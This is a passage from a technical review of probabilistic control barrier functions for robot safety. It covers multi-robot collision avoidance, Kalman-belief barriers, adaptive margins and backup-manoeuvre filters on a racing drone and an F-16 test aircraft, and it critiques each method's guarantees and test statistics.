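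The robot needs the largest margins when the noise distribution is unknown. *A Risk-Aware Control* (2023) requires the CVaR condition to hold for every distribution in a family, in case the noise model is wrong. If the family contains all distributions with a given average and variance, and h is linear in the noise, the required margin equals Cantelli's, which is 45 standard deviations at a step risk of 0.05 percent. A chance constraint that must hold for the same family needs the same margin, so replacing CVaR with a chance constraint would not let the robot walk closer to the edge.

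## Teams of robots avoiding collisions with one another

When the obstacle is another robot instead of a fixed wall or ramp edge, both robots' controllers change the distance between them, so the barrier constraint involves both control inputs.

Take two robots that face each other on a line. Let h be the gap between them, and let u₁ and u₂ be their velocities, positive when a robot moves away from the other. Without noise, the constraint is

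u₁ + u₂ ≥ −k h.

A central computer that runs both robots can pick any two velocities that satisfy this. Robots that decide for themselves need separate rules, which they get by splitting the right-hand side:

u₁ ≥ −p k h and u₂ ≥ −(1 − p) k h,

where p, between 0 and 1, is the first robot's share. The two rules add up to the original constraint, so the robots need not communicate if both know p.

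Splitting the constraint can slow the robots down. With k = 1, equal shares and a gap of 2 m, each robot may approach the other at up to 1 m/s. If the second robot is parked, the first is still limited to 1 m/s, although the joint constraint would allow 2 m/s.

For robots moving in a plane, a common barrier function is h = ‖x₁ − x₂‖² − D², where x₁ and x₂ are the positions of two robots and D is the smallest permitted distance between their centres. A team needs one such function for every pair, so ten robots need 45, and each robot has to satisfy nine constraints at once. Clark notes that a filter with several constraints may have no solution.

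Clark's 2020 simulation was an early test with noise acting on the agents' positions, velocities and sensors. Ten agents start evenly spaced on a circle of radius 150, and each heads for the opposite point, so all the direct paths cross at the centre. The agents must stay at least 10 units apart. They came too close under a plain linear controller, but Clark's zeroing filter steered them around the centre and kept them far enough apart.

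An ordinary filter that ignored the noise also prevented collisions, although it changed the desired controls more. The test therefore does not show that accounting for noise made the agents safer. Clark gives no collision rate over repeated runs. The zeroing theorem is also false, so it does not guarantee any agent safety with probability one.

### From uncertain positions to a velocity limit

*Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2019) places a chance constraint on each pair of robots. At each step, the pair's barrier constraint must hold with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. The robots know every position only to within a fixed error, and a bounded random disturbance acts on their velocities.

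The filter cannot check this directly because the true positions are unknown. It therefore replaces the measured distance along each axis with a shorter one that the true distance exceeds with the required probability. It also subtracts the largest possible effect of the disturbance. This gives a linear limit on the two velocities, which a quadratic program can enforce.

Suppose two drones on a line must keep their centres at least 1 m apart. Each position error is uniformly distributed between −20 and +20 cm, and the measured distance is 1.5 m. With k = 1 and no disturbance, the limits are as follows.

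| Required probability | Distance the filter assumes | Fastest closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors ignored | 1.50 m | 42 cm/s |
| 90% | 1.28 m | 25 cm/s |
| 99% | 1.16 m | 15 cm/s |
| 100% | 1.10 m | 10 cm/s |

Certainty is possible here because the two errors together cannot exceed 40 cm.

In two or three dimensions, Luo and colleagues add up the conditions for the separate axes, which counts the minimum distance once per axis. Even without noise, their formula keeps robots in a plane at least 1.41 times the required distance apart. For drones in three dimensions, a required distance of 1 m becomes 1.73 m. Without noise, the formula reduces to the ordinary pairwise constraint only for robots on a line, although Luo and colleagues state the result without this restriction.

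In the first simulation, six wheeled robots swap places at up to 10 cm/s, with disturbances of up to 7 cm/s. Two robots collided under an ordinary filter that treated the measurements as exact, but none collided under the new filter at the 90 percent safety level. No collisions occurred in 50 random trials with different numbers of robots, or among 11 simulated drones that formed the letters M, S, F and T. The computation took less than 2 ms per drone on average.

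The proved guarantee is much weaker than these results because the 90 percent applies to one pair at one step. Six robots form 15 pairs. If the pairs were independent, all 15 constraints would hold at a given step with a probability of only 21 percent. For the 55 pairs of drones, the probability would be 0.3 percent. The robots did far better partly because breaking a barrier constraint does not immediately cause a collision.

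When a robot's filter has no solution, the robot stops. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this can deadlock the team. Stopped robots can also collide, since disturbances of 7 cm/s on each can push two of them together at 14 cm/s.

### How the risk adds up

Barthel Sorensen and colleagues bound the risk for a whole team by adding up the risks of all its pairs. The sum is a valid bound even when the pairs are not independent. Ten robots form 45 pairs, so if the total risk is limited to 1 percent and divided equally, each pair is allowed about 0.022 percent. Each robot belongs to nine pairs, so its own risk is at most 0.2 percent.

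A lower risk per pair requires a wider gap. If noise typically shifts each robot by 3 cm in a step, the gap between two robots typically changes by 4.2 cm. The table gives the margin each pair needs for a total risk of 1 percent in one step. The last column uses Cantelli's inequality, as in the ramp example.

| Robots | Pairs | Risk per pair | Margin, normal noise | Margin, only average and variance known |
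|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 10 cm | 42 cm |
| 10 | 45 | 0.022% | 15 cm | 2.8 m |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.0002% | 20 cm | 30 m |

If the designer knows that the noise is normally distributed, a larger team needs only slightly wider gaps between robots. Without that knowledge, the required gaps soon become too wide to be practical as the team grows.

An equal division also wastes risk on pairs that are far apart. A robot in a plane can touch at most six others of the same size, so a team of 100 has at most about 300 close pairs. Dividing nearly all the risk among those pairs would reduce the margins in the last row to about 17 cm and 7 m.

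### More room for the robot at greater risk

*Decentralized Safe Navigation for Multi-agent Systems via Risk-aware Weighted Buffered Voronoi Cells* (Lyu, Dolan and Luo, 2023) divides the floor among the robots. In the basic version, each robot's cell contains the points closer to that robot than to any other. A gap between neighbouring cells leaves room for the robots' bodies. Robots that stay in their own cells cannot collide, whatever controllers they use.

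Basic cells depend only on position. Lyu and colleagues also account for motion by scoring how close each pair of robots is to breaking its barrier constraint. The score rises as ḣ + k h falls. They sum each robot's scores with all the others and rescale the total to between 0 and 1.

The boundary between two cells then shifts toward the robot with the lower total, so a robot in the middle of a crowd gains room from its less threatened neighbours. A fast robot also gets a larger cell, mostly in its direction of travel. The paper calls the score "risk", but it is not a collision probability, and the model contains no noise.

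Lyu and colleagues simulated six robots swapping places, then 16 robots in three trials with random pairings. The robots' centres had to stay at least 40 cm apart, and no pair came closer. A keep-to-the-right rule resolved deadlocks. They report no travel times, so the tests do not show whether the new cells let the robots move faster than basic cells would.

The safety proof relies on each robot being inside its own cell whenever the team is free of collisions. The printed formula does not ensure this. With k = 1, if two of these robots pass each other at a relative speed of 0.5 m/s with their centres 50 cm apart, both are outside their own cells. The algorithm has no rule for that case.

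### When a robot does not do its share

Splitting the constraint or the floor works only if every robot cooperates. Suppose the two robots on a line have equal shares, k = 1 and a gap of 4 m, and the second robot ignores its rule and drives toward the first at a constant 1 m/s. The first robot's rule never requires it to back away. They collide after 2.2 seconds if the first robot approaches as fast as its rule allows, and after 4 seconds if it stands still.

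Cells have the same weakness, since a robot that leaves its cell can hit a neighbour that has stayed in its own. Lyu and colleagues' scheme also rewards aggressive driving, because a robot that speeds up takes room from its neighbours.

A robot can protect itself by treating the other as a moving obstacle and taking on the whole constraint:

u₁ ≥ v − k h,

where v is the speed at which the other robot approaches. In the example, the first robot stops when the gap is 1 m and retreats if it gets smaller. This works only if it can move at least as fast as the other robot.

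Luo and colleagues tested this approach with seven robots, two of which ignored the rest. The other five knew which two these were. With a required probability of 80 percent there were no collisions, but one robot made a long detour.

An agent that is trying to collide is harder to avoid. In a three-dimensional simulation by Barthel Sorensen and colleagues, five pursuers with a top speed 50 percent higher than the evader's chased it for 50,000 seconds. The evader had 3.7 collisions per 100 seconds with the time-to-collision barrier function and 16.2 with one based on distance. According to the paper, the evader would almost always violate its constraint, so the probability bound does not apply to it.

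In a group, the guarantee for backup manoeuvres also requires that avoiding one agent never breaks the constraint with another, whatever the others do. An evader with pursuers on several sides is unlikely to have such a manoeuvre.

### Certificates for moving obstacles

*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) bounds the probability that one agent avoids all moving obstacles over a whole time horizon. Each robot needs this kind of guarantee, but the method checks an existing controller without correcting its commands.

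Their first version adds the obstacles' positions to the agent's state. The set of collision states is then fixed in the larger space, so the discrete form of the exit bound B₀ + bT applies even if the obstacles move randomly. However, each obstacle in a plane adds at least two variables, which makes a good function B much harder to find.

The second version keeps the original state and uses a different function B at each step. It requires the obstacles' paths in advance, and all obstacles in the tests followed known paths. The table gives the proved chance of staying safe for 10 steps.

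| System | Obstacles in the state | One function per step |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, one obstacle | 22% | 81% |
| Oscillator, two obstacles | 13% | 73% |
| Simplified quadrotor, one obstacle | 21% | 95% |

The 95 percent result took about 12 minutes to compute, far too long for a robot to repeat as traffic changes.

The printed theorem for the second version also moves the obstacles backward in time, because it numbers the functions by the steps remaining but the obstacle positions by the steps elapsed. It therefore treats an oncoming vehicle as one driving away, and could certify a robot as safe when it is on course for a head-on collision. Numbering both in the same direction corrects the theorem.

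### Sampling the whole team

Simulating the whole team avoids dividing the risk among pairs, because each run shows whether any pair came too close. Margapuri, Kazanjian and Kosaraju (2025), in *Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using ψ-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees*, use groups of 50 simulated runs to bound the probability of a violation. Their bound covers the team, and so each agent, provided the real starting positions and noise resemble the simulated ones.

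Fifty runs are too few to show that the risk of a violation is low. At 90 percent confidence, the paper's formula gives an upper bound on that risk of at least 14 percent even if no run has a violation, while the exact binomial formula would give 4.5 percent. Showing that the risk is below 1 percent takes 700 runs without a violation under the paper's formula and 230 under the exact one.

The tests used teams of two and three agents. A violation means the safety margin fell below a tenth of its largest observed value, which can happen without a collision. With three agents and the strongest noise, 10.2 percent of runs had a violation. The paper lists a bound of 16.2 percent for this case, but that figure omits the observed rate, which the paper's theorem adds. The full formula gives a bound of about 35 percent.

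Margapuri and colleagues also add a term to h that favours controls pointing away from the other agent. When they gave this term more weight, violations fell from 20 to 14 in 100 runs with three agents. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four.

### Controlling the density of a crowd

A crowd of 720 agents has 258,840 pairs. *Mean-field control barrier functions for stochastic multi-agent systems* (Tomaselli, Maffettone and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate constraint for each pair by constraining the crowd's density, which describes the share of agents near each point. The barrier function is a threshold minus a measure of how much the crowd overlaps with danger zones. The filter needs only one constraint, however many agents there are.

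In a very large crowd, individual random movements average out and the density changes predictably, so the zeroing condition works for the density. In their introduction, Tomaselli and colleagues repeat Clark's refuted theorem for single agents, but their result for crowds does not depend on it.

In one simulation, 100 leaders herded 720 followers into a goal area, and both groups had to avoid five round danger zones. Without the filter, the share of leaders in the zones settled above 12 percent and the share of followers peaked above 4 percent. With the filter, both shares stayed close to zero. The filter slightly reduced the share of followers that ended up in the goal area, from 99.9 percent to 96.9 percent.

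In another test, 720 agents spread out over a square with five danger zones, and the filter kept nearly all of them out of the zones. The proved limit is much weaker. By the paper's definitions, the threshold of 0.01 guarantees only that fewer than about 37 percent of the agents are in the zones, and an evenly spread crowd would satisfy the constraint with 10 percent of its agents there. The simulation therefore probably scaled the overlap differently from the printed definition.

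This method does not guarantee the safety of any individual agent. If the constraint allows at most 1 percent of 720 agents to be in danger, seven can be in danger at any moment, and they may be the same seven throughout. The constraint also does not prevent agents from colliding with one another, because the density does not include the distances between them.

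## Robots that know their position only through noisy sensors

Most safety filters assume that the robot's exact position is known. A real robot has only an estimate from cameras, satellite signals or other sensors, so a filter that keeps the estimated position in the safe region can still let the robot crash.

Suppose the wall robot's estimate of its distance is 30 cm too large. With k = 1, applying the constraint u ≥ −k h to the estimate lets the robot hit the wall at 30 cm/s. This can happen even if the motion has no noise. *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) describes such a crash with a real quadrotor, which had to fly a figure of eight without hitting a physical barrier. When the filter treated the estimate as the true position, the quadrotor slowed near the barrier but still hit it. The quadrotor stayed clear when the filter allowed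 for estimation error.

### A running estimate with a stated uncertainty

Many robots estimate their position with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate and the variance of its error. Between measurements, the filter moves the estimate according to the commanded motion and raises the variance, because the real motion is noisy. When a measurement arrives, it moves the estimate partway toward the measured value and lowers the variance.

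The variances of the estimate and the sensor determine how far the estimate moves toward a new reading. If the estimate has a variance of 0.3 m² and the sensor 0.1 m², the estimate moves 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent, of the way. Its standard deviation falls from 55 cm to 27 cm, which is also lower than the sensor's 32 cm.

The estimate and its variance describe a normal distribution of possible positions, called the belief. The belief is exact if the equations of motion and measurement are linear and the noise is normal. For other systems, an extended Kalman filter replaces the equations with linear approximations around the current estimate.

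### A barrier on the whole distribution

Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, place the barrier function on the belief instead of the position. For the wall robot, let m be the estimated distance and s its standard deviation. The belief barrier function is

h_b = m − z s,

where z is 1.28 for a permitted risk of 10 percent and 2.33 for 1 percent. It is nonnegative exactly when the probability of being beyond the wall at that moment is within the permitted risk. The safety filter requires

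rate of change of h_b ≥ −h_b.

Between measurements, m changes at the commanded velocity u and s² grows by σ² per second, so the constraint becomes

u ≥ zσ²/(2s) − (m − z s).

With σ = 0.1, a permitted risk of 1 percent and an estimated distance of 1 m, the robot may approach at 65 cm/s when s is 10 cm and at 48 cm/s when s is 20 cm. A filter that ignored the uncertainty would allow 1 m/s in both cases. When s is 10 cm and the estimated distance is 23 cm, h_b is zero and the robot must retreat at 12 cm/s, because its uncertainty keeps growing until the next measurement.

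Vahs and colleagues put a plus sign before the uncertainty term in a worked example for a drone, where their general formula correctly has a minus. At a permitted risk of 10 percent, the printed version would allow a 90 percent chance that the drone is beyond the wall.

In principle, a robot can satisfy the constraint by keeping its distance or by moving in a way that limits its uncertainty. When a car's heading is uncertain, its sideways error grows with its speed, so driving slowly helps. But the constraint includes only the growth of uncertainty between measurements, so it does not steer a robot toward places where its sensors work better. The drone model in the experiments is linear, and the controls do not affect the variance. *Information Control Barrier Functions* (2024) aims more actively to prevent localisation failures through control.

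### Does the proof need the refuted theorem?

Between measurements, the mean and variance of the belief follow ordinary differential equations without noise, so the argument for noise-free systems shows that h_b stays nonnegative. The proof therefore does not use the refuted zeroing theorem, which concerns a barrier function driven by Brownian motion.

A new measurement can make h_b negative by showing that the drone is closer to the wall than expected. With the variances in the example above and a permitted risk of 1 percent, Vahs and colleagues calculate that this happens for at most 9 percent of measurements. Averaged over all possible readings, the risk after a measurement equals the risk before it, so measuring is not itself dangerous. To reduce the share of measurements that make h_b negative to 1 percent, Vahs and colleagues add a margin. In this example it is 47 cm, on top of the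 1.27 m that the belief barrier already requires.

The permitted risk applies at each moment, so the total risk grows over a journey, as it did for the lane-changing car.

### Simulations and flights

Vahs and colleagues simulated 100 runs of a wheeled robot driving around a circular obstacle with a 1 m radius, with a permitted risk of 1 percent. Position measurements arrived ten times a second with a standard deviation of 20 cm. They compared the belief filter with Clark's stochastic filter for noisy measurements and with a predictive controller that plans 40 steps ahead.

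| Controller | Collisions | Average time to goal | Computing time per control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's stochastic filter | 3 | 4.01 s | 0.8 ms |
| Predictive controller | 3 | 3.35 s | 350 ms |
| Belief filter | 1 | 4.10 s | 0.8 ms |
| Belief filter with margin for measurements | 0 | 4.16 s | 1.7 ms |

A difference of three collisions to none would arise by chance about one time in four. The differences in time are clearer. The belief filter with the extra margin took 24 percent longer than the predictive controller, which plans its path around the obstacle in advance. But at 30 updates per second, the predictive controller needed about ten times the available time to compute each control, so it could not have run on a real robot in this form.

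In the hardware test, a small quadrotor flew through a U-shaped corridor in which the position noise rose from 8 to 20 cm and then fell to 15 cm. Vahs and colleagues allowed a 5 percent risk. An ordinary filter violated the safety requirement, while all 20 flights with the belief filter avoided collisions. Twenty successes are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent. The belief filter also made the drone stop in front of an obstacle and move slowly around its wider side, which took 5 to 10 seconds.

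In another flight, a fan blew on the drone while an operator tried to steer it out of a box. The drone measured only its velocity, so its position uncertainty kept growing, and the filter held it closer and closer to the centre. The drone stayed inside, but if the uncertainty keeps growing, the filter eventually has no safe position left. In a box 2 m wide, this happens once the standard deviation exceeds 61 cm, if the probability of being past each wall is limited to 5 percent.

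In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended belief barriers to an unknown and changing number of moving objects. They represented the belief with sample points, called particles, and tested the method in simulation and underwater.

### Separating the two sources of risk

The probability that the robot leaves the safe set at any time during the horizon is at most the sum of two risks: that its estimated position leaves a smaller safe set, shrunk by a margin, and that the estimation error exceeds that margin. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (Zhao, Cai and Yin, 2026) combines this sum with the expectation-based bound used for the robot on the narrow path. If the estimation error has a standard deviation of 5 cm, a margin of 17 cm keeps the risk of exceeding it to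 1 percent over 20 measurements.

*Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2021) applies a similar approach to driving in dense traffic. It calculates confidence intervals for the estimation error and includes them in the conditions that limit collision risk.

### A margin that follows the variance of h

In *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*, Lin and Egerstedt put the uncertainty directly into the constraint on each step:

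average next h − β × (standard deviation of next h) ≥ α × (present average h).

The averages and standard deviation come from the belief, so they reflect motion noise and measurement noise. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the robot approach more slowly. The weight β also changes with distance. In the obstacle test, β is 3.93·e^(−7h), where h is the estimated distance, so it is large next to an obstacle and almost zero one unit away.

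This test simulates a point robot crossing a corridor with 11 obstacles to a goal 12 units away. Each step adds motion noise of 0.06 units in each direction, and position measurements have an error of 0.2 units. Lin and Egerstedt ran each of the three filters 500 times with α = 0.9. The values in the last column follow from these settings once the Kalman filter has reached a steady state.

| Filter | Runs without collision | Runs that reached the goal | Must retreat when closer than |
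|---|---|---|---|
| Average of h only | 69.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Variance-aware | 99.0% | 100% | 0.36 units |
| Chance constraint | 95.8% | 12.6% | 2.4 units |

When the robot had to estimate which obstacle surface was closest, the shares without a collision fell to 62.2, 95.6 and 75.8 percent, in the same order.

Lin and Egerstedt attribute the chance constraint's low success rate to a margin that is the same at every distance. The choice of α = 0.9 matters at least as much. As with the robot on the ramp, a chance constraint with α = 0 gives the same guarantee, and the robot would then have to retreat only when it is within 0.46 units of an obstacle. Most of the difference in mobility may therefore come from the settings.

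The chance constraint's collision rate is also surprisingly high, since its settings allow a total collision risk of only about 1 percent over 240 steps. This is probably because each filter considers only the closest of the test's 136 flat surfaces, so the robot can hit one obstacle while backing away from another.

The bound on the exit probability does not depend on β, so it is the same for the variance-aware filter as for one that uses only the average. For a robot that starts 0.5 units from a boundary, with motion and measurement noise of 0.03 units per step and α = 1, the bound over 50 steps is about 17 percent, while the true risk with β = 0 is about 1.5 percent. With α = 0.9 and 240 steps, as in the obstacle test, the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it provides no guarantee.

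The distance-dependent weight can also fail when the position is very uncertain. If the estimated distance is 1 unit with a standard deviation of 0.5, the robot has a 2.3 percent chance of already being past the boundary, but β is only 0.004.

### Robots that must turn to fit

Lin and Egerstedt extend the method to rotations, which do not add like distances. Turning a drone 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result if you reverse the order. Lin and Egerstedt therefore describe each error as a small movement in the robot's own frame, and correct the average of h for the curvature of h.

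The first test used a wheeled robot whose heading changed randomly by about 6 degrees per step. Without the filter, its final positions spread along a curved band, which a normal distribution fits poorly. With the filter, all 500 runs stayed in the safe set.

In the other test, a disc of radius 0.5 units had to pass through a vertical slit. Its main controller tried to keep its orientation fixed, but the filter turned the disc to fit through. None of the 500 runs had a collision, so the true collision rate is probably below 0.6 percent. Lin and Egerstedt did not compare their filter with others in these tests.

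### A corridor 1 m wide

A margin that is too wide can block a passage completely. A robot 0.6 m wide in the middle of a corridor 1 m wide has 0.2 m of free space on each side, so it cannot pass if the margin on each side is more than 0.2 m.

Suppose the standard deviation of the robot's position estimate is 10 cm in the worst part of the building and 5 cm in the corridor. A fixed margin of three standard deviations, based on the worst value, is 30 cm everywhere and blocks the corridor. A margin based on the local value is 15 cm in the corridor and leaves a strip 10 cm wide for the robot's centre.

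| Uncertainty in the corridor | Fixed margin of 30 cm | Local margin | Chance of overlapping a wall with the estimate in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | Blocked | 15 cm, open | 0.006% |
| 10 cm | Blocked | 30 cm, blocked | 4.6% |

With the local margin, the robot can pass through the corridor as long as the uncertainty is below 6.7 cm. At 10 cm, it could pass only with a margin of two standard deviations or less, and the risk at any one moment would then be at least 4.6 percent.

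Driving more slowly does not by itself lower that risk, and a longer crossing gives the position estimate more time to go wrong. But it does let the robot take more measurements. If the robot stands still at the entrance and averages four independent readings, each with an error of 10 cm, its uncertainty falls to 5 cm and it can enter the corridor without weakening its safety margin. It must then keep its uncertainty that low while it crosses.

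### Relaxing the margin when progress stalls

van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, develops a filter with an adaptive margin, called CALM-CBF. It starts from an existing method that assumes a maximum position error and tightens the barrier constraint enough to cover every position within that error. The required margin depends on the error and on how steeply the terms in the constraint change with position.

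The existing method uses the largest error and the steepest slopes found anywhere. CALM-CBF uses an error limit for the robot's current location and slopes from the part of the map the robot can reach in its next two steps. When progress stalls near an obstacle, a supervisor lowers the speed limit and narrows the margin by ignoring some of the steepest slopes. It restores both once the robot is moving freely again.

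The simulated robot is 1 m square, and fixed beacons make its position estimate more accurate in some places than in others. Van Dolderen tested each filter in three runs through a series of gaps and three through a cluttered area. The table gives the clearance each filter needed beyond the robot's diagonal of 1.41 m.

| Filter | Gaps | Cluttered area | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error and slopes everywhere | 0.97 m | 1.08 m | No |
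| Local error only | 0.45 m | 0.41 m | No |
| Full CALM-CBF | 0.34 m | 0.34 m | Yes |

There were no collisions. Most of the improvement came from the local error limit, and the original safety proof still holds if this limit is correct. The narrowest gap was 1.75 m wide, 0.34 m more than the diagonal, so the gap test does not show whether CALM-CBF could pass through a narrower one.

Adaptation did not prevent deadlock when the sensors were noisier. Raising the largest standard deviation from 10 cm to 15 or 20 cm left the robot stuck, in one run at each level. Making the supervisor wait longer between changes reduced the number of changes from 56 to 5 but lengthened the journey from 35 to 44 seconds.

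### What the relaxed margin guarantees

The thesis proves safety only when the filter uses the steepest slope in every relevant part of the map. For the relaxed levels, it proves that a narrower margin permits at least as many states as a wider one. It does not prove that the additional states are safe.

Suppose a round obstacle has a radius of 1 m, h is the squared distance from its centre minus 1, and the position error is at most 30 cm. With k = 1, the slope used for the margin must be at least 2.3 to keep the robot out. If the supervisor relaxes it to 2, the robot can approach until its estimated distance from the centre is 1.26 m. Its true distance may then be 0.96 m, 4 cm inside the obstacle. A lower speed limit delays and softens the collision but does not prevent it.

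In the gap test, the supervisor used on average the 93rd percentile of the slopes, so the proof did not cover the whole run. Even at the strictest level, the steepest sampled slope may be lower than the true maximum.

The error limit is not guaranteed to hold either. Van Dolderen sets it at three standard deviations and gives the confidence as 99.7 percent, but that figure is for one dimension. For a position in a plane with equal errors in both directions, it is 98.9 percent. At 50 estimates a second, a 35-second run could then contain about 19 errors beyond the limit.

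The supervisor would not help in the 1 m wide corridor. The distance to a flat wall has the same slope everywhere, so ignoring the steepest slopes leaves the margin unchanged. With 10 cm of uncertainty, the robot would still be stuck, with a lower speed limit.

### When standing still is not safe

A robot blocked at a narrow gap can usually wait, but other systems drift toward danger unless the controller acts. Suppose x must stay between −1 and 1 and moves according to ẋ = x + u, so without control it accelerates away from the middle. The controller must push left near the right edge and right near the left edge. With h = 1 − x² and k = 1, no control satisfies the constraint for every possible position if the estimate of x is zero and the error may exceed 0.58.

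Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, show that a filter can satisfy its constraint all the way and still steer a system into a region where no single direction of push is safe for all its possible positions. They add further barrier functions that keep the system out of such regions, which restricts it to part of the original safe set. The approach does not solve the example with two edges, because pushing away from one edge moves the system toward the other.

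All these margins depend on an accurate estimate of the error. If a Kalman filter's estimated standard deviation is 5 cm but the true value is 10 cm, a robot at the edge of its permitted strip in the corridor has a 6.7 percent chance of overlapping the nearer wall, instead of 0.13 percent. Learned vision systems are prone to such errors on images unlike their training data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) estimates the additional uncertainty from unfamiliar measurements and adapts the safety filter to it.

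## Fast drones and a fighter jet

A racing drone and a modified F-16 are the fastest machines described here that have flown with barrier functions, and neither has a stated probability of safety. Their guarantees assume that the vehicle moves exactly as its model predicts, with no wind. Four other methods allow for disturbances, by assuming a known limit on them or by stating a probability of safety, but these methods have been tested only in simulation.

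### Keeping an escape open

Like the car on the race track, a fast vehicle can be in a safe position but no longer able to avoid leaving it for an unsafe one. To check for this, the designer chooses a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover or turning away, and a backup set, which is a small set of states where the vehicle can safely remain. At each control cycle, a computer simulates the manoeuvre from the present state. If the predicted path stays in the safe set and ends in the backup set, the vehicle can still stay safe by using the manoeuvre. The new barrier function h_I is the smaller of the minimum value of h along that path and the margin by which the path ends inside the backup set.

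The vehicle may fly at any speed while h_I is positive. Limited control force is also less of a problem than usual, because the backup manoeuvre is always an allowed control. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the backup is usually safe but conservative. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, found that a good backup manoeuvre gives a safe region close to the largest possible in many practical problems.

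Without a backup, a filter may suddenly find no permitted control. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) simulates a drone that follows a path through three obstacles at just under 1 m/s, with no disturbance. With acceleration limited to 0.5 m/s², the filter had no solution at 352 recorded moments, and the drone flew through an obstacle. A limit of 0.75 m/s² was enough to prevent this. The applied command differed from the desired one during 36 percent of the flight when the drone's target moved at 0.6 times its normal speed, and during 52 percent at 1.6 times.

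### A racing drone at 104 km/h

Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, used braking to a hover as the backup for a drone that a human pilot flew inside a virtual fence. The usual quadratic program needs the slope of h_I, which takes too long to compute on the drone's 10-gram microcontroller. They blended the two commands instead:

u = (1 − s)·u_des + s·u_backup, with s = e^(−β h_I/v),

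where v is the speed toward the fence and β is a constant. Far from the fence s is close to zero and the pilot has control. When h_I reaches zero, s is 1 and the backup has full control, which keeps the drone inside. Dividing by v makes the braking start earlier at high speed without restricting slow flight near the fence. It also leaves s undefined when h_I and v are both zero, so the smoothness that the safety proof requires fails there.

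In the main test the drone reached 104 km/h, began to brake 15 m from the fence and came no closer than 1.7 m, although the pilot kept pushing toward it. The drone tilted by nearly 90 degrees to brake at an average of about 31 m/s², or more than 3 g. Under the simple constraint ḣ ≥ −k h, with the same limit on deceleration, it would need 27 m instead of 13 m to slow from this speed, because the braking would be hardest at the start and then ease, whereas the backup can brake hard all the way.

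In another test the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 m, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell at up to 60 km/h and stopped 1.8 m above the ground. In a simulation of the same fall without air resistance, the drone peaked at 70 km/h. A freely falling object reaches that speed after 19 m, so the simulated filter must have begun to add thrust at least 50 m above the ground. A hard stop could have started much later. The filter was therefore more conservative vertically than horizontally.

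The proof does not account for wind. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues, 2024) accounts for it by assuming a known limit on the disturbance and surrounding the predicted backup path with a tube that widens over time. The backup path counts as an escape only if the whole tube is safe. For the racing drone, a gust that adds at most 1.5 m/s² of acceleration could shift the stopping point by about 60 cm during the 0.9 seconds of braking. The paper tests the method on a simulated point mass and a rotating spacecraft.

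### The F-16 flights

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, applied the same kind of blending to the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 rebuilt as a test aircraft for flight software. They ran the tests in September 2024 at Edwards Air Force Base, with a human pilot on board. They know of no earlier flight of a barrier-function controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

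The filter, called Guardrails, adjusts the roll rate and the load factor, which is the force the pilot feels in multiples of normal weight. It had to keep the load factor between 0.2 and 4 g, the altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and the aircraft on one side of a virtual fence. An aeroplane cannot brake to a hover, so the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The turn's radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the airspeed, g is the acceleration of gravity and φ is the bank angle. The table assumes a speed of 200 m/s.

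| Bank angle | Load factor in a level turn | Turning radius |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.2 g | 7.1 km |
| 60° | 2.0 g | 2.4 km |
| 75° | 3.9 g | 1.1 km |

An aircraft flying straight at the fence needs at least one turning radius of room, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. A steeper backup turn has a smaller radius, so it lets the pilot fly much closer to the fence, but the load limit restricts how steep the turn can be.

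In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and the pilot kept partial control throughout. While the pilot pushed against the floor, the aircraft moved gently up and down. As it neared the floor, the backup gained influence and pushed it up, which gave the pilot more influence to push it down again. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this motion by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but they preferred not to. They also found that the filter intervened fairly far from the floor, which made the flight more cautious than necessary.

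In the fence test, the filter banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward the fence, and the filter reduced those commands to small roll rates. Later tests combined the limits. In one, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees beside the fence and returned control when the pilot turned away. The pilot then banked hard toward the fence again with the nose down. The filter kept the aircraft out of the forbidden airspace and capped the commanded load at 4 g when the pilot pulled up sharply at the altitude floor.

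The measured load still exceeded 4 g by fractions of a g in some tests. The filter limits only the command, and in its model the load factor follows the command with a simple delay and cannot overshoot. The real control system is more complicated. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes and call the overshoots minor violations. To address them, they suggest adding a margin to the command or modeling the actuators better.

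Wind would cause a similar error, because the model leaves it out. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, an aircraft heading straight for the fence takes about 18 seconds to turn parallel to it. A wind of 20 m/s toward the fence would carry it 370 m in that time, and the predicted backup path would omit this drift. The flights also cannot supply the missing probability. Even if the 14 test points were independent samples of the same task, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 percent.

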